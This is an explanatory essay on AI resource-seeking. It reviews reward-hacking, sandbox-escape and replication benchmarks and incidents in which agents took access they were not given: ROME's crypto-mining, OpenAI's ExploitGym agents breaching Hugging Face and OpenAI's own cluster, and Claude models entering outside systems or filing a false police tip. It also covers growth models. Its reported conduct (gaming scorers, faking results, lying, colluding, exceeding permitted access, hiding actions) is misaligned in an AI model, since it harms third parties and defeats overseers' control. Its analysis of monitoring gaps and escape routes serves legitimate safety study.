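Most of the newest tests replace dramatic scenarios with routine tasks that offer a shortcut. The security startup Gray Swan launched one such test in December 2026 to measure reward hacking, which means finding a way to look successful without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. One agent, which had to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

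Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another Google model from the same month, cheated in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating rates among models on sale at the same time differ by a factor of almost 80, so whether an AI would break rules to get a job done depends on the model.

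Low rates are also recent. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five advanced models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

An agent that fakes a test result has gained no money or computing power, so cheating is not the same as resource-seeking. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests a reason to care about it anyway: the habit may carry over to settings where more is at stake. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic research from August, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But Gray Swan's figures come from small tasks, so they can't measure how far a habit carries over.

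### Reaching outside the sandbox

Anthropic's sandbox tests are more relevant to resource-seeking because the agent can get access that its task doesn't include. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives Claude models routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something useful, such as a file or a password, lies just outside the sandbox, but the model has no permission to leave. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, some with deadlines or warnings about the consequences of failure.

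Siren distinguishes looking outside the sandbox from "misaligned use", which means using what is there in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Anthropic also ran an escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the results when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for vetted customers. The table shows both tests alongside a measure of test awareness from Anthropic's behavioural audits.

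| Model | Misaligned use in Siren | Used outside material in the separate test | Audit transcripts where awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% | 39% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | – | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 3.1% | 43% |

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and the rate in the separate test fell to about a twelfth between the two. If better planners automatically took more, the rate should have risen, because Mythos 5.2 is the more capable model. Something about how Anthropic made the later models was enough to overcome whatever pull toward extra access they have, at least on these tests. This fits Omohundro's original claim that the drives are present unless someone counteracts them.

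Anthropic's researchers have not identified what did the counteracting, but they think that examples of good behaviour and training on respecting boundaries may have helped, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*. The newer models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They mostly looked and then left things alone, which is much better than taking them, but reaching outside this often is still a concern.

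In Siren, removing the deadlines and the warnings about failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Adding a description of the sandbox with six plain rules cut it by 68% to 96%. An agent with a strong drive for the extra access would have responded more to pressure and less to a reminder of the rules. The agents' behavior looks more like uncertainty about what they were allowed to access. Combining the rules with a tool for reporting weak spots and a check on each action before it ran reduced misaligned use to zero in five of the six models.

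### Replication tests

A motive to seek resources matters less if an agent can't get them. In April 2025, Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which measures the abilities an AI would need to spread without help: getting resources, obtaining a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), running the copy on other computers, and keeping it there. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models they tested. With ten attempts at each task, it had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when only the hardest versions counted. It did poorly at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would last.

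The AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that two models had scored above 60% on its replication tests by the end of 2025. The report draws on tests of more than 30 systems. No model had tried to replicate without being asked, and the institute thought an attempt in real conditions was unlikely to succeed. Those scores are a year old, and models have improved too much since then for 60% to be a guide to what they can do.

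An agent can score highly on separate tasks and still have a low chance of completing the whole sequence. If it needed to complete four steps in a row and had an independent 60% chance of success at each, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. That low rate is reassuring only if failed attempts have consequences. An agent that can fail unnoticed and try again will eventually succeed, while one whose first failure alerts the owner of the computers may get only one attempt. A replication score is therefore of little use for estimating the speed of a takeover without a figure for how often people notice failed attempts, which RepliBench doesn't measure.

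### Agents that run a business

An agent can also get resources legally, by earning them. Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in February 2025, has a model run a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one human who tried. But it was erratic, and in one run it wrote to the FBI to report the $2 daily fee as a cybercrime.

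A year later such breakdowns were no longer the main concern. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year on the second version of the benchmark. It lied to suppliers and promised refunds it did not pay, and in a variant with competing machines it arranged with its rivals to keep prices high. More thinking doesn't always bring in more money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at its "high" effort setting, not at the maximum.

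Growth from $500 to $8,000 in a year is four doublings, or one every three months. At that rate the agent would own a billion dollars a little over four years later. It couldn't reach that amount, because a single vending machine has a limited number of customers and the simulation doesn't let the agent open a second business or buy a factory. We can therefore learn little from the doubling time of an agent's wealth unless we know where the growth stops.

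Real shops are harder to run than simulated ones because the customers are people. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it paid, gave discounts to anyone who asked, and turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. Newer models mostly stopped the losses in a second phase later that year. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* then got their own AI-run vending machine and persuaded the AI to give away its stock, including a PlayStation.

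An agent that can earn money but gives it to anyone with a persuasive story won't accumulate much, which would hinder a takeover attempt. This weakness may not last, because developers have strong commercial reasons to fix it.

### Models that suspect a test

In all these tests of motive, the model may recognize that it is being tested and could behave better than it would outside a test. In the blackmail study, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in an evaluation.

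Newer models suspect tests far more often. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The 43% in the table is a narrower measure. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it counts only transcripts where awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice, and that it comes from an audit of the model's internal workings as well as its words. cheema also complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

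Better training or better detection of tests could explain the fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about which explains newer models' better behaviour. In the table, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same awareness scores, 36% and 35%, yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside material in Siren at least eight times as often. Awareness alone can't easily explain a gap that large. The comparison is rough because the awareness scores come from different transcripts than the Siren results, and a model might recognise one kind of test and miss another. Still, it makes better training the likelier explanation for a good part of the fall.

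Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. When Anthropic edited a transcript of an incident to make it clearer that the people were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and still attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats everything as a simulation. That seems right, since the model is bad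 at telling whether a situation is real.

Disguising tests better may not keep models from recognizing them for long. The AI Security Institute set up an agent program called OpenClaw on its own research platform, initially without internet access, and asked it to find out how and why it was there. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research.

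### Resources for a task and resources without limit

Most of the resource-seeking in these tests ends when the task ends. In Siren, for example, a model that takes a password uses it to finish its job. Chin (2026) likewise argues in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that systems resist shutdown because they are pursuing a goal, have tools and understand their situation, not because of a survival instinct. Outside such tests, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 outputs it monitored, and these actions also served the user's task rather than a separate goal of the model's.

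The catastrophe that Carlsmith and Bostrom describe also requires an agent that keeps acquiring resources after it has enough, like Bostrom's paperclip maker. Published tests hardly check for this. They typically stop when the model finishes, refuses or gets caught, so they can't distinguish an agent that would have kept a password for later from one that would have deleted it. A direct test would give an agent a job it can complete, leave money and computing power within its reach, and keep recording for weeks after the job is done.

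In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs gave the model a goal without an upper limit. The prompt told it to do whatever it takes to end the year with as much money as possible. An agent that lies to suppliers under that instruction shows what it will do for an owner who wants wealth, but not that it wants wealth itself. Many owners do want wealth, so an AI system could seek resources without limit while doing what someone asked. Tests designed only to detect a model's own goals would miss this behavior.

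## Incidents in which AI agents took access or computing power

Since late 2025, AI developers have reported several cases of agents taking access or computing power that nobody had offered them. Almost all happened while someone was training the agents or testing them for another purpose. The tasks were artificial but involved real servers, and in a few cases the agents' actions affected real people.

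### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

ROME is a language model for programming, built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba and trained partly by reinforcement learning on tasks in sandboxes. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for digital coins.

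The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular times, so the team compared them with its records of the model's activity. The traffic had occurred while ROME was running code, and the team found in its logs that ROME had started the steps responsible. ROME had diverted some of its training processors to cryptocurrency mining. It had also opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba Cloud, of a kind that can let outsiders past the firewall.

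ROME was not asked to take these actions and did not need them to complete its tasks. The team calls them "instrumental side effects" of training, which is an odd phrase because "instrumental" describes a means to an end and a side effect isn't one.

The mining was instrumental only if ROME had a goal that coins could serve. Coins wouldn't have helped with its assigned tasks, because its reward depended on completing them and money couldn't raise its score. A training episode also ends when the task does, leaving little time to spend the coins. ROME might have had another goal that money would help with, but the team quotes no reasoning from the model that points to one.

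ROME's behavior may have a more ordinary explanation. Reinforcement learning works by trying many actions, and an agent with a terminal will sometimes try strange ones. Intruders often install mining programs on cloud servers, and ROME may have reproduced this pattern from the roughly one million code repositories it learned from.

The best clue would be where the coins went. If they went to a stranger's account, ROME had probably copied or downloaded someone else's program. If ROME had set up the account and kept the key, the case for resource-seeking would be much stronger. The team's write-up doesn't give the destination, the amount mined or how long the mining lasted. The incident shows that training can produce behaviour that looks like what instrumental convergence predicts, but it is weak evidence that the agent arrived at that behaviour by reasoning.

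ROME was not an especially capable model, solving about 57% of the problems in a standard software repair test when the best scores were far higher. The team's training measurements didn't reveal the mining, which might have gone on for much longer without the cloud company's firewall. In response, the team built training data meant to teach the model safer behaviour, such as staying within the limits people set.

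### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 provides much better evidence about motive, because investigators could read the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, with many of the usual safeguards switched off. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag.

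The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

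According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run in May needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in a shared store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. Some got access to the internet later that month, and on June 26 agents gained administrator control of the store. They used it so heavily that it broke down on July 4. OpenAI then blocked the flaw it knew about and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. It restarted its tests on July 7.

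METR's timeline of what followed uses Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, evening | An agent with an impossible task leaves a request for help in the rebuilt store. Three hours later, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
| July 9 | A second agent, with a larger budget, takes over the first one's work and begins to give out assignments. Agents also break into a machine that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and use it to reach the internet. |
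| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them. |
| July 11, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents soon drop other projects to join in. |
| July 11, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and others spread from there. |
| July 12, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment, including leading coordinators. |
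| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the agents that remain. |

About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for several services, including the company's messaging system. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to administrator-level control in several server clusters.

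The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and reject any obtained without using the intended flaw. METR found that the attack was mainly an attempt to find records of other test runs at Hugging Face and learn from them how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on July 9 and received full marks.

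OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to a simpler motive, the search for solutions to copy. METR thinks this motive mattered less because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution. On either account, the agents broke into Hugging Face as a means to an end, so "instrumental" fits this incident in a way it doesn't fit ROME.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that stopped considering what would help with their own task and started collecting access, credentials and information because the group might find them useful. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and the agents had only a narrow task with a definite end.

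Self-preservation was much less evident. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but could help the others learn about the scorer. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take part. Bostrom's point about duplicates may apply, since the other agents would continue to pursue the same goal. Alternatively, the models may have learned to help other agents because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate.

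### How much the attack says about other agents

The conditions were unusual. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they had worked. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, mostly ones with an impossible task and a large budget for trying.

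Training had also encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as the run went on, and that some had earned rewards. In one case, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, had no tool for doing so, and took control of the whole machine to change it. Turner's later view that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it describes this better than a theorem about random goals does. The training run also complicates Thorstad's reply that an agent's values come from its upbringing, because here the agents learned something their designers did not intend.

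Not every agent took part. One that read about the attack on the board called it "clearly unethical" and concluded, "We won't." Another paused before running unauthorised commands, then continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The agents that joined often knew that the attack was outside their task. Knowing this stopped a few agents, but it did little to keep others from being swayed by messages from hundreds of agents.

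METR's account is incomplete. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that these agents lied. The agents in at least 96 transcripts had also faked the recorded results of some actions. The fakes METR found were small experiments meant to fool the scorer, and METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to fool people.

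The data cover just over 90% of what the agents did on the board between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI chose the period and could remove confidential details from the published report, though outside scrutiny of such incidents has grown since. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also agreed not to assess whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for takeover.

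### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

OpenAI already had a system that reads its agents' reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems during ExploitGym.

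The first estimate is probably somewhat generous, because it concerns the monitoring OpenAI had in August, and a pattern is easier to recognise once an investigation has described it. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI had already received several, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

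One internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a day after agents took control of the software store, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the run as unnecessary. After the breakdown in July, the leaders handling the response still didn't understand what the board meant.

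Noticing therefore took about a day in June, while agreeing that the situation was serious took more than three weeks.

Most of the attack on Hugging Face ended when agents stopped running on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face removed the rest a day later. As far as anyone has established, OpenAI did not end the attack. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

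By then, agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network. On July 19 they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and an alert that day led to a proper investigation. On July 20, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. It made its role public the next day.

Some of the access that agents had taken remained after they were gone. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to regain administrator control of the software store. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by July 23, then found one more version still in use and shut it down on July 29.

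### Anthropic's disclosures

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described less dramatic cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a key or a fee. It also got around the limits of its own web tool and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than its earlier security incidents.

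The best-known case is a false police tip, and it involved no resources. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, as it had been assigned to do. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there claiming that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam.

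The delay was 81 days. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic was also unaware of the tip for most of that time, discovering it more than two months after the model sent it.

Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. The Hugging Face agents did the same on a far larger scale. The false tip looks more like carelessness, because nothing was blocking the model and it failed to stop before affecting the real world.

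The more serious incidents had come to light over the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

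Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during the AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was deliberately enabled and that the model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. Fortune (2026) reports that agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then erased the evidence.

Detection times varied enormously across these cases.

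| Incident | Began | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents control OpenAI's software store | June 26 | July 5 | 9 days |
| Hugging Face shuts out the attackers | July 11 | By July 13 | About 2 days |
| OpenAI connects its agents to that attack | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January | August | About 7 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip | July 18 | By October 7 | More than 2 months |

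People quickly found the incidents in which agents overloaded a server or attacked a company with its own security staff. Incidents in which an agent did something brief and then finished its task took months to find. An agent that meant to stay hidden would try to make its actions look like these quieter incidents, so the short delays in the table are a poor guide to how fast people would notice it.

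### Breaking out, breaking in and escaping

News reports tended to call all these events escapes. The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut more usefully distinguishes breaking out, breaking in, full escape and infiltration from inside. Roughly, an agent breaks out when it gets past the limits of its sandbox, and breaks in when it enters someone else's system. After a full escape, a copy of the model would be running on computers that its developer doesn't control. An agent that infiltrates from inside stays on the developer's computers and gains control over them.

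ROME escaped containment when it opened its outside connection. The four Claude models broke into other systems but hardly needed to escape first, because the faulty set-up had already put them online. OpenAI's agents escaped on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face over the following days. By July 19 they had also infiltrated part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

None of these cases is known to have been a full escape. OpenAI's public timeline has 16 entries, from the first note in May to the shutdown in July, and none of them describes an agent copying the model's weights to an outside machine. The programs that agents left on Hugging Face's servers could fetch commands and send back results, but the models doing the planning still ran at OpenAI.

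This dependence was a serious weakness. When many of the agents stopped on July 12, the attack largely collapsed, although Hugging Face didn't lock out the rest until the next day. Agents that had copied themselves elsewhere might have continued.

Infiltration from inside a developer may be the more worrying route, because the developer's own clusters already contain the models and the processors to run them. An agent that controlled such a cluster wouldn't need to rent or steal anything else for a while. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to their cluster only briefly before the company responded, so there is no evidence of what they would have done with more time.

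### Were the agents "rogue"?

Several writers objected to the word "rogue", which was common in headlines that summer. Fortune quoted a critic who thought such language risky and said that, in Anthropic's case, the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* criticizes breathless headlines and describes the Hugging Face attack as a company testing two models on a set of puzzles. Goncalves De Oliviera's *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?* also urges scepticism, but treats the incidents as a practical problem for companies.

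The objection fits Anthropic's four cases fairly well. People had told the models to attack a target and wrongly said it was a simulation. Anthropic reports that the models never left the exercise they were given, never hid their actions, and in some cases tried to stop.

It suits the Hugging Face attack less well. The instructions there allowed agents to use only one particular flaw, and many agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their task. To satisfy a scorer, they disobeyed their instructions, though no evidence suggests that they were pursuing a goal of their own unrelated to the test. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom discusses an article that rejected the word for this attack, but considers the attack the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of ability.

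Whether these agents should be called "rogue" matters little for instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot isn't rogue in the critics' sense either, since it would rob banks only to win at chess.

### Access that people could take back

OpenAI's agents were running commands on another company's servers less than three days after a request for help. OpenAI took about twelve days from that request to understand what had happened and respond. The agents therefore acted faster than OpenAI responded, which is the kind of speed that matters for a takeover. Hugging Face, however, cut them off about two days after they first read its files, and by then they had found nothing that helped them with the scorer.

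The agents' access was also easy to revoke. Hugging Face ended it by cancelling credentials. One agent METR describes got an error message when its access was revoked, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait until it recovered.

None of the agents in these incidents gained lasting control of anything physical. They did not run a factory or a power station, and nobody has reported that they bought equipment or hired anyone. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has sketched how an attack of this kind could lead to takeover, but all the physical steps would come after the attack.

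The January case shows that an intrusion can go unnoticed in old transcripts for months, so other agents may well have briefly held access that nobody has discovered. An agent is much less likely to have been running a factory undetected, because a factory needs deliveries, electricity and people to repair it.

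## Models of how fast an automated economy could grow

Models of an industrial explosion start from the point where factories no longer depend on people, after which industry can grow as fast as it can copy itself.

The mathematics behind these models is much older than its use for AI. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

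### An economy with one product

In one model, an economy's only product is a standard block, which can serve as raw material, a tool or part of a robot. Making one block uses up $a$ blocks as materials. Making one block a year also takes a stock of $K$ blocks in the form of buildings, tools and robots, and a fraction $d$ of that stock wears out each year.

Of each block produced, $a$ therefore goes into materials and $dK$ into replacing worn-out equipment. The rest can become new equipment, and each extra block of yearly output needs $K$ blocks of it. The growth rate is

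$$g=\frac{1-a-dK}{K}$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.4, $K$ is 0.8 and $d$ is 0.1. Materials take 0.4 of each block and wear takes 0.08, which leaves 0.52. Dividing by 0.8 gives a growth rate of 0.65 a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate, or about 13 months. The formula doesn't include the number of workers, because the robots are part of $K$.

So far, new equipment starts work the moment it exists. Suppose instead that it takes half a year to build and install. By then the economy is larger by a factor of $e^{0.5g}$ and needs that much more new equipment than it did at the start, so the same surplus supports slower growth:

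$$g\,e^{0.5g}=0.65$$

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.505, or a doubling time of about 16.5 months.

Delays slow growth more when the economy would otherwise grow faster. If better methods raised the growth rate without delays from 0.65 to 2, output would double in about four months. With the half-year delay, doubling would take more than seven months.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

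Real products aren't interchangeable blocks. A steelworks needs ore and electricity, and no amount of spare steel will make up for a shortage of electricity. Input-output analysis therefore replaces the three numbers with three tables. Table $A$ records how much of every product each industry uses up as materials, $B$ records the equipment and buildings it needs, and $D$ records how much of these it must replace each year. If $x$ is the list of all industries' outputs and everything grows at the same rate $g$, then

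$$x=Ax+Dx+gBx$$

All production goes into materials, replacements or new equipment, with nothing left for people to consume. Von Neumann's maximum growth rate is the $g$ at which some mix of outputs satisfies this equation, and only one mix does.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applied the method to US government tables that cover 402 industries in 2017. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder found that an economy with AI and robots in place of all its workers could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.

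Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds complications one at a time. The table gives the doubling times in years, and each row includes the complications in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants keep their present hours | Plants run day and night, with some downtime | Every plant runs every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
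| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

These rates are far above anything in today's economy because people currently consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them. In an economy that can manufacture its workers, a labor shortage would not limit how many factories are worth building.

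Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000, works around the clock, and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. In the technical series, making both robot bodies and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present working hours. Growth would still be very fast, but a ten-year process would take nearly twenty, so the August essay goes a little too far in claiming that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

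Consumption makes a similar difference. The essay gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, roughly twice the doubling time without construction delays. The bottom row of the table includes those delays and is a better guide.

Energy is the hardest part of the economy to copy quickly. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this through energy payback time, the time a power source takes to generate the energy needed to build it. An economy can't keep doubling faster than its power supply can produce the energy for its own expansion. If today's solar panels supplied all the electricity and electricity replaced fossil fuels, the doubling time would be about 17 months. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth for a while, but building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil.

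All this assumes that companies keep their 2017 production methods, which they chose when workers were expensive. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers what happens if those methods change without any new inventions. Factories could drop offices and whatever else exists only for human staff, and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. They could also return to older methods. A steel mill from 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel, which becomes an advantage when robots are cheap. In Binder's central range, such an economy would double every four to eight months. This is much less certain than the one-year figure, because it combines several adjustments that nobody has tried together.

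### Why the first doubling is slow

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already produces the mix of goods that maximizes growth. In that mix, machinery makes up about 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States today, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with 5%. An economy that makes mostly consumer goods and services has to shift much of its production before it can grow that fast.

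Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for the quickest way to make this change while consumption stays at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small and the economy can direct a lot of investment to them. Electricity takes much longer, because the industry is already large and power stations and grids need a lot of equipment. Its first doubling takes 2.4 years if plants run day and night, and 4.3 years if they keep their present hours. With construction delays and realistic saving, the likely time is four to five years.

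The August essay estimates that the first doubling of electricity would take about four years and the second two more. Robot production would rise on a similar schedule, from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Tearing down houses, shops and offices for their materials would save at most a few months, because most of these buildings are in use and their parts would help little in building factories.

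Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, and thinks factory employment might rise while the boom lasts. An AI that tried to take over early in the transition would therefore still depend on large numbers of human workers. It would be in a much stronger position after the second doubling, when robots could do most of their work.

### What the one-year figure assumes

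Binder's calculation rests on these assumptions:

- AI can already do all the work that people do, including controlling robots in messy physical settings.
- Factories can mass-produce the robots and chips at roughly the expected cost.
- An industry with twice as much of every input makes twice as much output.
- Investment goes where it adds most to growth, and neither law nor public opposition stops it.
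- In the fastest cases, people consume nothing beyond what production itself requires.

The most important assumption by far is that AI can do all human work. In August 2026, Binder wrote that AI systems were not close to this and that attempts to automate Binder's own job had failed. The model doesn't predict when the assumption will become true. Economists who predict that AI will add only a little to growth may therefore not dispute Binder's arithmetic. Binder points out that their forecasts amount to predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be correct.

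A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, made the same point more bluntly. In this user's view, Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is.

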